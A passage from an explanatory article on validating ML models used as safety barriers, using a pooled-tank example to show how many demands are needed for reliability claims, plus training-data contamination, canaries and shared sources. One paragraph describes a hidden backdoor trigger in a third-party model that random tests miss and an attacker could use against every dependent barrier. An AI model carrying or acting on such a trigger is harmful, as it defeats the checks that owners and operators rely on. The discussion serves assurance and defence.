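Each model update restarts the count. According to Adelard, even a change in the order of the training data can significantly alter the model, so any change to the training is likely to require complete revalidation. Suppose the owners of 1,000 identical tanks pool their records and the vendor updates the model every three months. They would see about 2,500 demands between updates, enough to support a claim of roughly 1 failure in 800 demands. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 before the next update would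 take 12,000 tanks. The evidence can also go out of date without an update, for instance if a sensor drifts and the model receives readings unlike those in its tests.

Buyers often can't find out what data a vendor used to train a model. If those data included the test cases, or public examples very like them, the model will probably do better in the test than in service. Adelard also warns that a third-party model could contain a backdoor, accidental or malicious, that makes it misbehave in specific circumstances. Random test demands are unlikely to include the trigger, but an attacker who knows it could use it against every barrier that depends on the model.

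Ghanem suggests asking vendors to disclose how much their training data overlaps. He also suggests canaries, which are marked examples that a tester plants in public sources to see which models pick them up. If two models both reproduce the mark, their vendors probably used the same source, but two models that don't reproduce it may still share thousands of other sources. If the vendors don't answer, an owner can still count their products as one barrier, as in the redesigned tank.
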